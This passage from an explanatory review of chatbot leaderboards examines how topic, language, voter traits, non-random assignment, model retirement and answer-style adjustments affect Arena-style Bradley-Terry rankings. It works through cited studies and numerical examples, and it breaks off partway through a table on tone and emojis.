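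Chance explains part of the shortfall from 1. With 53 categories and 53 models, a model has on average about 70 decisive votes in a category, which gives its win rate a standard error of 6 percentage points. Models with similar win rates will therefore swap places even if topic makes no difference. But chance is unlikely to account for the largest shifts. None of the eight Claude models in the release ranks in the overall top 20, yet three of them are in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 ranks 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 decisive votes and lost 30. Its win rate there differs from its win rate elsewhere by more than 8 standard errors. Across about 2,800 combinations of model and category, chance should produce a few differences of 3 standard errors, but not one of 8.

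Topics also differ in what the votes measure. In mathematics, a vote can be checked against the right answer. Jung and colleagues had two language models mark the answers and kept the 2,143 problems on which the models agreed. In 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong, and visitors picked the right one 74% of the time. When both answers were right, visitors still chose a winner in 56% of cases. Political and historical disputes often have no right answer. In 81 decisive votes where at least one answer took a side, the one-sided answers won 54%, which is too close to half to show a preference either way. An early version of Kimi K2 ranked 16 places lower on such disputes than it did overall, though it had few votes there.

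### Splitting the votes by language, task and time

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, split the same release in other ways. They kept 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, in 116 languages. They fitted one Bradley-Terry ranking to all of these, then separate rankings for each language, each language family, each of Arena's ten task categories (such as code or creative writing) and each combination of task with language or family. They skipped groups with fewer than 50 votes, which left 388 group rankings.

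The global ranking predicted the winner with more than 70% confidence in only about 11% of votes. Rankings for a single language or language family had far more widely spread scores, made much more confident predictions, and gave the actual winners a higher probability on average. Splitting the votes by task alone, or by the hour they were cast, barely increased confidence. Moondra and colleagues conclude that language drives much of the disagreement between voters. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average from one language family to another, and Grok 4, third overall, came last of 52 in the family that includes Arabic and Hausa.

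One problem with this evidence is that the language groups can be very small. A ranking of 52 models has 51 free scores, and some groups have little more than 50 votes. If a model has only two votes in a language and wins both, the regression pushes its score up without limit. The ranking's predictions then look very confident, and they also look accurate, because Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had fitted it to. Task groups have less of this problem because they are much larger (the mathematics category alone has 8,035 prompts). So the contrast between language and task may partly be a contrast between small and large groups. Moondra and colleagues do compare their groups with random ones, but a random group is only a fair control if it is as small as the language group. Testing each ranking on votes held back from the fitting would settle whether group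 size explains the contrast.

In small groups, some models are also never compared with each other. Among Italian creative-writing prompts, an experimental Llama 4 model beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat an Amazon Nova model, but neither of the first two was ever compared with either of the last two. The regression still ranked all four together. The differences among the 15 most-used languages are more credible because they are based on more votes. Even among these languages, a model can rank near the top in one and much lower in another.

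Moondra and colleagues report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. This is not evidence that groups of voters disagree, because the same figure would arise if every voter had the same 64% chance of preferring the better model of each pair. Out of every 100 votes, 36 would then go to the worse model and cancel 36 of the other 64, for a total of 72.

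They also found five rankings that together "cover" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a chosen probability, such as 65%. Five rankings that were confident about every pair but unrelated to the voters' preferences would each be right about half the time, so at least one of them would be right for 1 − (1/2)^5, or 97%, of votes. The rankings chosen at the 65% level include ones for Thai prompts and for Arabic prompts about code, which suggests that much of the coverage arises by chance in this way.

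### A ranking for each prompt

Splitting votes into finer groups soon leaves too few in each. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of SQL, a database query language, which accounts for 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They estimate that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so a ranking for SQL would require around a million votes in total. Their method, also called Prompt-to-Leaderboard, instead trains a language model to predict the ranking from the prompt's text, so it can use votes on similar prompts.

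Training begins with a small language model that can already follow instructions. Frick and colleagues remove its last layer, which would normally choose the next word, and put in a layer that outputs one number for each model on Arena. For a prompt z, these numbers serve as Bradley-Terry scores:

P(A beats B on prompt z) = σ(θA(z) − θB(z))

The numbers start out random, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded results of past votes more probable. An ordinary Bradley-Terry regression uses the same criterion, but here the scores can change with the prompt. If they didn't, the output would be the usual leaderboard. The network takes only the prompt as input, not the two answers, so it can rank the models on a new prompt without running any of them. One version also outputs a number for how likely a tie is on that prompt, which a Davidson model with a single ν cannot do.

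The user then chooses a set of prompts, such as questions that a company's customers have asked. For each pair of models, the program averages the predicted win probabilities over this set. Usually no single set of scores reproduces all of these averages exactly, so the program fits a second Bradley-Terry model to match them as closely as possible. Repeating this with another set of prompts gives the ranking for another mix of topics.

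Frick and colleagues trained networks of several sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, on as many as 1.5 million votes covering 130 models. They then tested how well the networks predicted 41,507 further votes between 34 models. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes better than a coin flip, and the best network improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. For prompts in Chinese and in mathematics, the combined ranking came close to the one calculated from actual votes after only 100 to 250 prompts.

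They also ran a live test on Arena from 19 to 27 January 2025, using four of the networks as routers that sent each prompt to whichever of 34 models they predicted would do best. All four routers scored higher than the best single model, Google's Gemini-exp-1206. The top router scored 1389 points and Gemini scored 1364, which implies that the router would win about 54% of comparisons between the two. The advantage was much smaller on LiveBench, a test of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, where the largest network scored 59.3 and the best single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 59.2.

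The candidates in the live test all date from late 2023 and 2024, so the results show that the method worked then but don't show how current models rank. The network has no output for a model that was missing from its training votes. Changing the prompts also doesn't change whose preferences the network predicts. A hospital that enters its own medical questions gets a prediction of what Arena's visitors would prefer, which may differ from what its doctors would prefer.

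### Average wins and average quality

Frick and colleagues average win probabilities instead of scores because a higher average score doesn't guarantee more wins. Suppose model A scores 3 points above model B on 30% of prompts and 1 point below on the other 70%. A's average lead is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2. But A wins 95% of the time on the first group and 27% on the second, or 47% overall, so B wins more often. A reader who wants the model that people will prefer more often should choose B, while one who cares how much better the answers are might choose A.

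Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study the second aim. They want to rank models by average utility, where utility is a model's quality for one user on one task. One vote per user and task isn't always enough for this, however many users vote. In the example, A has the higher average utility but gets 47% of the votes. It would get the same share if B were slightly better on every prompt, by about 0.1, so we can't tell from the votes which model has the higher average.

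Asking the same person to compare the two models on the same task more than once can distinguish the cases. Two verdicts would agree about 70% of the time in the first case, where most prompts have a clear favourite, and about 50% of the time in the second. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats a ranking needs grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models, and that no method can achieve slower growth. The naive method of estimating utility differences for each user and task and then averaging them can need a number of repeats that grows with 1/Δ².

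They then tested how the mix of topics affects this number. They grouped the prompts in the 2025 Arena release into 30 clusters and used the votes to give five models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a simulated utility in each cluster. Next they searched for a mix that would be hard for the naive method, changing each cluster's weight by up to a factor of five while keeping every model's average utility the same. The naive method needed 1 comparison per user and task to find the right order with Arena's own mix, and 96 with the hard mix. One of the three improved methods needed 16 with either mix, while the other two needed 1 with Arena's mix and at most 4 with the hard mix.

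Changing the mix of topics can therefore make the correct ranking much harder to recover, even when that ranking stays the same. In the simulation, this took an extreme change. The naive method still needed only one comparison at mixes up to 80% of the way from Arena's to the hard one. The simulation also allows unlimited users and treats repeated verdicts as independent. In practice, a person who sees the same two answers again may just remember their first vote, and Arena's visitors had cast fewer than three votes each on average by January 2024.

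### What 20 topics leave unexplained

If topics were the main reason that a single score per model fits badly, giving each model a separate score for each topic should improve the fit. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tried this for one particular failure of the Bradley-Terry model. Using 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024, they found that votes between closely related models are more lopsided than the scores imply. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%. To measure the effect, they multiplied the score gap by a factor k for each kind of relationship:

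log-odds that i beats j = k × (si − sj)

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it as 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same developer.

Topics could produce this pattern. Two unrelated models may each be better on different topics, so their wins partly offset each other when an analyst pools the votes, which brings the result closer to even. Siblings tend to be strong and weak on the same topics, so pooling hides less of the gap between them. Bakshi and colleagues checked this in two smaller releases that include the prompts. They sorted the prompts into 20 topics by the words they contain and let each model's score vary by topic. In the 2025 release, siblings' scores rose and fell together across topics more than those of unrelated models. But the multipliers moved further from 1, rising from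 1.24 to 1.46 for versions, from 1.15 to 1.20 for sizes and from 1.17 to 1.24 for other models from one developer. With 50 topics they were even higher.

Differences between these topics therefore don't explain why siblings' votes are so lopsided. Differences within a topic still might, since a topic such as code covers both one-line fixes and whole programs. In a separate experiment that gives some support for this, four LLM judges chose between three answers to each of 200 Arena prompts. When a near-copy of one model replaced an unrelated model among the three, it took votes mostly from the model it resembled. Bakshi and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 in log-odds when they pooled the prompts. When they compared choices within each prompt, the effect was only 0.03 and not clearly different from zero. Sibling models also tended to win on the same prompts. An evaluator who adjusts for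 20 topics should therefore not assume that the prompts within each topic are interchangeable.

### Is one ranking good enough for a typical user?

One defence of the single leaderboard is that most people have no special use in mind, so an average over many topics suits them well. The category rankings partly support this. In 50 of Jung and colleagues' 53 categories, the correlation with the overall order was at least 0.76, so a model near the top overall is usually a reasonable choice. The order is also robust to the problem with siblings. Correcting for it moved no model by more than 8 points on the older Arena data, mainly because about 89% of votes there are between unrelated models. However, that correction kept Arena's mix of prompts, so it doesn't test whether the order would hold with another mix.

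The larger a model's lead, the less likely it is to depend on the mix of topics. If 30% of the prompts are about software or AI, and model A beats model B on a share p of them and a share q of the rest, A's overall win rate is 0.3p + 0.7q. For a reader who never asks about software or AI, only q matters. If A's overall win rate is at least 65%, q must be at least 50%, even if A won every prompt about software and AI. If A wins 75% of those prompts, an overall win rate below 57.5% means that B is better on the rest. A 57.5% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 52 points on Arena's scale, and Moondra and colleagues report that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena's website on 4 May 2026. The order among those models could easily change for a reader whose needs differ from those of Arena's visitors, although the leaderboard still separates them from much weaker models.

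If people specialise, the model with the best average can also be everyone's second choice. Suppose that in the first example 45% of visitors only write code and the other 55% only want help with writing. B then ranks first overall, but the coders would be better off with A and the writers with C. A single ranking is most useful to a typical user when each person's prompts resemble the whole mix.

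Arena's votes come only from people who visited the site, so they can't show whether its mix of topics resembles ordinary use. Checking that would take a sample of prompts from the users in question. Jung and colleagues built an interface where readers who know roughly what they need can pick categories, look at example prompts, set the weights and watch the ranking change. They tried it with ten practitioners, which is enough to show how people use such a tool but not whether they end up choosing better models.

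## What happens when prompts, voters and model pairs are not assigned at random?

On Arena, visitors decide whether to come, what to ask and whether to vote, but the site chooses which two models answer. If it chooses them at random, every pair of models gets the same mix of people and prompts over many votes. This protects indirect comparisons, in which two models are compared through their results against a third. If visitors picked the models themselves, programmers might compare A with C while novelists compared B with C. The results of A and B against C would then differ partly because programmers and novelists want different things.

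Random pairing does not affect who visits, what they type or who leaves without voting. It also balances visitors and prompts only across models that are on the site at the same time. Developers keep releasing new models and Arena retires old ones, so the visitors and prompts may differ considerably between two models that were never on the site together.

### People who judge their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, draw a causal graph for votes by people who write their own prompts. Their subject is preference learning, in which developers train a reward model (a program that predicts which answer people will prefer) and then use its predictions to train a language model. In the graph, a person's context C, such as their profession or their aim, affects the verdict by two routes:

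C → prompt → the two answers → verdict

C → how much the person values each answer → verdict

Assigning prompts at random removes the arrow from C to the prompt. C can still change which answer a person prefers, but it is then only an effect modifier.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts and lay users. Experts ask more about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than lay users do. A reward model trained on their votes may learn that jargon improves an answer to a niche question, when it does so only for experts. C affects the verdict because it changes the gap between how much someone values the two answers. As with prompt difficulty, a trait that raises both values by the same amount has no effect.

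This graph treats the prompt and the answers as the treatment. In an evaluation, the treatment is the pair of models, and Arena doesn't pick the pair according to C. C therefore doesn't confound an overall comparison of which model Arena's visitors prefer on their own prompts, but it does confound a comparison of which kinds of prompt suit which model.

Suppose that experts prefer model A to model B 70% of the time and lay users prefer A 40% of the time, whatever the prompt. Experts write 80% of the specialist medical prompts and 10% of the everyday health prompts. A's win rates are then

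specialist prompts: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

everyday prompts: 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43%

A ranking by category would suggest that A is better at specialist questions, although the type of question doesn't affect anyone's preference. A patient who chose A for a specialist question because of that ranking would have a 60% chance of preferring B's answer. Arena's ranking for expert prompts has the same ambiguity, as do methods that predict a ranking from a prompt's text.

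An evaluator who knew C could compare the models separately for experts and lay users. But Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that the only information about voters in Arena's public data is the language of their prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from demographics and past conversations.

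Adjusting for C also requires overlap, so some lay users must ask specialist questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the public dataset HH-RLHF to test what happens as overlap disappears. One part contains ordinary requests, with verdicts on which answer is more helpful, and the other contains attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, with verdicts on which answer is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic verdicts to each part using the other part's criterion, which made it possible to simulate people whose prompts don't match their aim (helpfulness or harmlessness). The experiment varied ρ, the probability that a person's prompt matches their aim, from 1 (as in the original data) to 0.5 (no relationship).

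They trained three reward models and gave each one the person's aim. The simplest took in the aim together with the text. The second processed the text first and then had a separate output for each aim. The third was also penalised if the processed text revealed the aim. At ρ = 1, all three did well on familiar combinations of aim and prompt, but their accuracy on unfamiliar ones was just under 55%, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy on unfamiliar combinations rose as ρ fell, and the third model did best, especially when ρ was high. The two aims often conflict and the extra verdicts were synthetic, so we can't use these figures to estimate how far a leaderboard would shift. But even when given every person's aim, the reward models could not learn how people with a given aim would judge prompts that nobody with that aim had written.

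Their other experiment tested the effect of answer qualities that tend to occur together. They based verdicts on two scores, weighting truthfulness at a quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. When they raised it from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the two qualities favoured different answers fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Testing on votes from the same source can therefore miss most of the loss in accuracy.

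### Options that depend on the chooser

A platform can also show different people different options. In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) study data in which each person's options depend on their tastes, as when a website recommends products. They call the resulting bias choice-set confounding and illustrate it with people choosing a pet.

| | Cat people | Dog people |
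|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of choosing a dog, with or without a fish on offer | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of seeing only a cat and a dog | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of seeing a cat, a dog and a fish | 25% | 75% |

If everyone saw the same options, 62.5% would choose a dog. But dog people make up 50% of those who aren't offered a fish and 90% of those who are, so 50% of the first group and 70% of the second choose a dog. An analyst who didn't know which people were dog people would conclude that offering a fish makes dogs more appealing.

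The bias arises only when the options people see depend on who they are and their preferences differ. Random pairing removes the first condition. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that without random pairing, a mixture of people with consistent preferences can produce any pattern of choices. If a platform picks models to suit its users, a cycle in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A might come entirely from who saw which pair.

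Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of this bias in two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. Other researchers had used the surveys to show context effects, in which the other options on offer change how much people like a given one. Allowing for context effects improved the fit, raising the log-likelihood by 85 for work trips and 96 for shopping trips. Once Tomlinson and colleagues included the travellers' characteristics, these gains shrank to 20 and 29 and were no longer significant (p = 0.08 and 0.36). Those characteristics had determined which options each traveller had, because the people who prepared the data counted walking as an option only for journeys under four miles, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household. The result for work trips is borderline, so a small context effect may remain.

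The second body of evidence is hotel bookings on Expedia. Tomlinson and colleagues estimated how likely each customer was to see the kind of list they saw, given search details such as the number of children, and gave more weight to unlikely lists. This sharply reduced customers' apparent dislike of high prices in all four choice models they tried. They explain that if the site has already picked hotels in the right place and of the right standard, customers are left to choose mainly on price. Similarly, if a platform compared models only on prompts that both handle well, style would seem to matter more than ability. However, Tomlinson and colleagues had no bookings from random lists, so they couldn't check whether the smaller price effect was correct.

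Tomlinson and colleagues' weighting method assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the options shown don't depend on anything else about the person. Everyone must also have some chance of seeing each set of options, and the analyst must estimate those chances correctly. The alternative is regression, which includes the person's characteristics in the choice model. The analyst doesn't need to know how the options were assigned, but the recorded characteristics must capture everything about the person that affects their preferences, and the model must have the right form. They consider these assumptions harder to satisfy. For example, the number of children in a party may help to explain which hotels a website shows, but it hardly describes someone's taste in hotels. Analysts can combine the two methods so that only one set of assumptions needs to hold, but the estimates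 become less precise.

In a simulation, people mostly saw options that they already liked. As this tendency grew stronger, the unadjusted models got better at predicting new choices from the same source and worse at predicting choices from random sets of options. A ranking that predicts next month's votes on the same platform may therefore still be wrong about users who see other pairs.

The assumption behind weighting is unusually plausible for routers, because a router's decision depends only on its inputs, which the operator can record. Without weighting, the bias can be large. Under the Rasch model, a large model with ability 1 correctly answers 27% of prompts of difficulty 2, while a small model with ability 0 correctly answers 73% of prompts of difficulty −1. If the router sends the hard prompts to the large model and the easy ones to the small model, the small model will look far better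 in the logs even though it is worse. Having both models answer the same prompts avoids this, but a router normally collects only one answer per prompt.

Weighting can't help if the router never sends a hard prompt to the small model, because there are no such answers to weight. The operator can restore overlap by sending a small random share of prompts to a model that the router didn't choose. Users will sometimes get a worse answer as a result.

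### Models that come and go

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed outside study of how Arena chooses which models to show. It combines records of about 2 million battles and covers 243 public models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had entered its own models on Arena, and they say this experience prompted the study.

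*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that, on their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of Arena battles, compared with 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. These figures come from some 5,800 battles collected between January and March 2025, an average of about 65 a day, so chance may account for much of a model's highest daily share. Arena replied, without denying that the rates were unequal, that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best models.

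The two sides also disagreed about the share of open models. Singh and colleagues estimate that proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, open-weight models (which anyone can download) 29.7% and fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open-source models left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and it put the share of all open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the dispute is mostly about what to count as open.

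Showing some models more often makes their scores more precise, but it also gives their developers more of Arena's prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data from Arena. Their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set with an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that scores on the live site would rise as much. If they did rise, the comparison would still be fair for Arena's visitors, because the model would answer their kind of prompt better, but it would mislead people with other kinds of prompts.

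Model retirement is more directly a problem of assignment. Arena listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that it had also cut the sampling of 205 of the 243 public models to almost nothing without announcing it. Either way, about 88% of open-weight models, 89% of open-source models and 80% of proprietary models had gone from the site. Arena's policy let it retire a model after 3,000 votes if, among other conditions, several developers offered better models at the same price or less. Retirement could therefore depend on a model's score, which depended on earlier votes. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models and explain retirements more clearly.

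Meanwhile, Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024, while Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024 and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. A model that left the site early was therefore judged mostly on English prompts.

Retiring a model while the mix of prompts is changing can distort a ranking. In one simulation, four models, A to D, competed on two kinds of task. Model B beat D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 battles mostly used the first task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. The simulation ranked the models twice, once with all four taking part throughout and once with D retired after the first 1,000 battles. Retiring D moved B and C up the ranking and A and D down, even though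 no model's abilities had changed.

Suppose B beats D in 90% of battles on the first kind of prompt and 20% on the second. If 90% of the early prompts were of the first kind, B would win 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83% of its early battles with D. If D stayed until the record contained equal numbers of both kinds, B's win rate over D would fall to 55%. Retiring D early would therefore leave B's win rate over D at 83%. A can also drop while it remains on the site, because each model's score depends on its opponents' scores. The mechanism is the same as in the reversal through a common opponent, with date in place of difficulty.

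Arena did not address this simulation. The simulation shows that the distortion is possible, but it doesn't measure what has happened on the site, because Singh and colleagues chose the win rates themselves. They also treat the ranking from all 2,000 battles as the true one, although that ranking reflects an arbitrary mix of the two tasks.

The problem is more plausible for Arena because there is evidence that language changes which model wins. Khalaf and colleagues calculated how often two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, disagree about which of two models is better. For the five most divisive pairs of models, the groups disagreed 42% to 47% of the time, usually because one model won on English prompts and the other on Chinese, Polish or Russian prompts. These pairs were the most extreme of many, so chance probably exaggerates the figures. A change in the mix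 of languages would matter less for less divisive pairs.

Singh and colleagues recommend retiring the bottom 30% of models in each category (proprietary, open-weight and open-source). This would spread retirements evenly across the categories, but the records of retired models would still go out of date. To deal with this, Arena could occasionally run old models on current prompts, or analysts could compare models only within the same period.

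Removing models can also leave too few comparisons connecting those that remain. The Bradley-Terry model can give every competitor a definite score only if, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If new models never meet old ones or any shared opponent, the votes contain no information about the gap between old and new. In a second simulation with seven models and 2,000 battles, Singh and colleagues recovered the true order when every pair could meet, but misplaced four models when only some pairs could. They present this as a risk for Arena and don't claim that its models have split into two unconnected groups.

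### Votes that nobody casts

When some visitors leave without voting, the effect on a ranking depends on why they left. Suppose half of all prompts get short answers, on which A beats B 60% of the time, and half get long answers, on which A wins 40% of the time. A's true win rate is 50%. If visitors vote on 80% of the short answers and 20% of the long answers, the recorded rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. The site's operators can correct this if they keep the prompts and answers that received no vote, because they can then measure how under-represented long answers are.

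Such records don't help when people leave without voting because they have no clear preference. Suppose half of the visitors have a clear favourite, with 80% of them preferring model A, and the other half would split evenly if they had to choose. A's win rate would be 65% if everyone voted, but 70% if only half of the undecided visitors did. The visitors who left may have written the same kinds of prompts as those who stayed, so the site would have to persuade a random sample of those who left to vote, or pay people to finish.

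### Choosing the voters

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) controlled who voted in their evaluation, HUMAINE. They work at Prolific, which recruits people for paid studies, and used it to recruit 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States at £9 an hour. They filled 22 groups to similar sizes, each defined by country and one other trait, which was age (18–34, 35–54 or 55 and over), ethnicity or political affiliation. One person could take part in several groups.

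Each participant chose a topic and talked to two unnamed models at once, sending both the same messages. After a required minimum of three exchanges, they picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four aspects such as communication style and trust. Only 10% of the overall verdicts were ties, compared with 30% to 40% on Arena, perhaps because the conversations were longer and the voters were paid. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the verdicts were ties. Petrova and colleagues suggest that an ordinary conversation may give people little basis for judging these qualities.

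To separate the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, they fitted a hierarchical version of the Davidson model. The advantage of model i over model j for a particular voter is

η = (θi − θj) + (ui − uj) / √3

where θ is a model's general score and u is the sum of three adjustments, one each for the voter's age group, ethnic group and political group. The chances of a win, a tie and a loss then follow the Davidson model described earlier, with scores on a scale half as large. "Hierarchical" means that the model also estimates how much the groups differ in general, and pulls each adjustment towards zero unless the votes support a larger one. Without this, a few odd votes in one group could look like a real difference in taste.

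Finally, they averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population in census data. This step may change little when recruitment is balanced. Suppose a model wins 59% of decisive comparisons with an opponent among the youngest voters, 50% in the middle group and 41% among the oldest. It wins 50% overall if the groups count equally, and 49% if they are weighted by population shares of 28%, 32% and 40%. If 80% of the voters were young, 15% middle-aged and 5% older, as could happen on a website open to anyone, the model would win 57%.

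Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Age made the most difference to the rest of the ranking. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth and tenth among Americans and Britons aged 55 and over. Chance contributes to all these shifts, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. But chance is unlikely to explain why age made the most difference, because there are fewer age groups than ethnic or political ones, so each should contain more votes and vary less by chance.

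Census weights correct only for the characteristics that the statistical model includes. The method assumes that participants of a given age, ethnicity and political group have the same preferences as other people like them, although a 60-year-old who does paid studies online may be more at ease with technology than most people that age. It also adds together separate adjustments for the three characteristics, so it can't represent cases where an AI model appeals to young people in one ethnic group but not in another.

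Petrova and colleagues chose the pairs of models with an algorithm that favours matches whose outcome is hard to predict. This yields more information per vote, but the pairs are no longer a random sample. With an LLM judge, this can cause a further problem because biases that cancel out over a random sample of comparisons may not cancel out over the selected ones (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*).

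HUMAINE's participants also chose their own topics, and Petrova and colleagues note that they did not control how complex the tasks were. The voter therefore still influences the prompt, as in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's graph. If older people ask more about health and younger people more about technology, a model that is good on technology will do better among the young even if people of all ages would judge any given answer alike. Developers can still use the age differences to see how each age group rates the models on the things it asks about. To find out whether age changes how people judge answers, researchers would have to give the same prompts to people of different ages, and some participants would then be judging answers to questions they would never ask.

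## Should answer length and style be adjusted away?

People and LLM judges tend to prefer long answers to short ones, and answers with headings and lists to plain paragraphs. Several leaderboards therefore estimate how much these features contribute to a model's wins and subtract that amount from its score. Their designers disagree about whether length is a confounder or a mediator. LMSYS's 2024 post *Does style matter?*, which introduced such an adjustment on Arena, treats it as a confounder. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) counts it among "undesirable mediators", although the paper also uses the word "confounder" in places.

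Answer length is a mediator in both Arena and AlpacaEval, because it depends on which models are compared and can't affect which models are chosen. Arena picks the two models before either answers, and AlpacaEval gives every model the same prompts.

Unlike adjusting for a confounder, which removes an error, adjusting for a mediator changes what is being estimated. The ordinary win rate shows which model's answers people prefer as written. The adjusted win rate estimates which model people would prefer if both wrote answers of the same length, a quantity statisticians call a controlled direct effect. Someone who will use a model without changing how it writes should look at the ordinary win rate. A company that plans to limit every answer to 100 words may care more about the adjusted one.

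### Padding or substance

The adjusted win rate is hard to interpret because longer answers often contain more. Imagine judges who care nothing about length and only want a worked example, which happens to make an answer long. Model A includes one in 80% of its answers and model B in 40%, independently of each other. If only one answer has an example, judges pick it 90% of the time. Otherwise they split evenly. A alone has an example on 48% of prompts and B alone on 8%, so A's win rate is

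0.48 × 90% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.44 × 50% = 66%

When the two answers are equally long, A wins only 50% of the time. A regression with a length term would fit these votes perfectly by giving the models equal scores and attributing A's whole advantage to length. A would then get no credit for explaining things more often, which is a real merit.

The extra words could instead be padding rather than worked examples, with judges favouring the longer answers only for their length. If the percentages stay the same, so do the votes, the lengths and the regression, but now the adjustment correctly shows the models to be equal. Votes and lengths alone can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to find out what the extra words contain.

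LMSYS acknowledges this problem. It gives the example of a model explaining its steps on a reasoning question, which may make the answer both longer and better.

Another reason for adjusting, given by Dubois and colleagues, is that developers who know a judge rewards length can train their models to write more. Length then becomes a worse guide to quality, even if it was a fair one at first.

### Arena's regression

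Arena calls its method style control. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values compare the answers on length in tokens (words or parts of words) and on the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Each one is a proportional difference:

z = normalised value of (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

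Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes a given gap count for more when the answers are short. A 20-token gap gives 0.33 before normalisation if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. The regression estimates the style coefficients γ and the model scores from the same votes, and each coefficient is the same for all models.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
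|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, a length difference of one standard deviation raises the longer answer's win rate from 50% to 56%, equivalent to about 43 points on Arena's scale.

The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore related to length. The regression does not include a measure of how much useful information each answer contains. If it did, the length coefficient might shrink in the same way.

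The next table shows how five models' overall ranks changed. Models can share a rank.

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first throughout. The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell behind most of the larger ones. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th. LMSYS also reports a substantial rise for Llama-3.1-405B, but in its figures that model stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

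Claude 3 Opus ranks 14th, 8th or 10th depending on which features the regression includes. The choice of features can therefore matter as much as the decision to adjust at all. LMSYS concedes that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. It also describes the analysis as observational and hopes to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

### Tone and emojis

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added each answer's tone and number of emojis to Arena's regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive.

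| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
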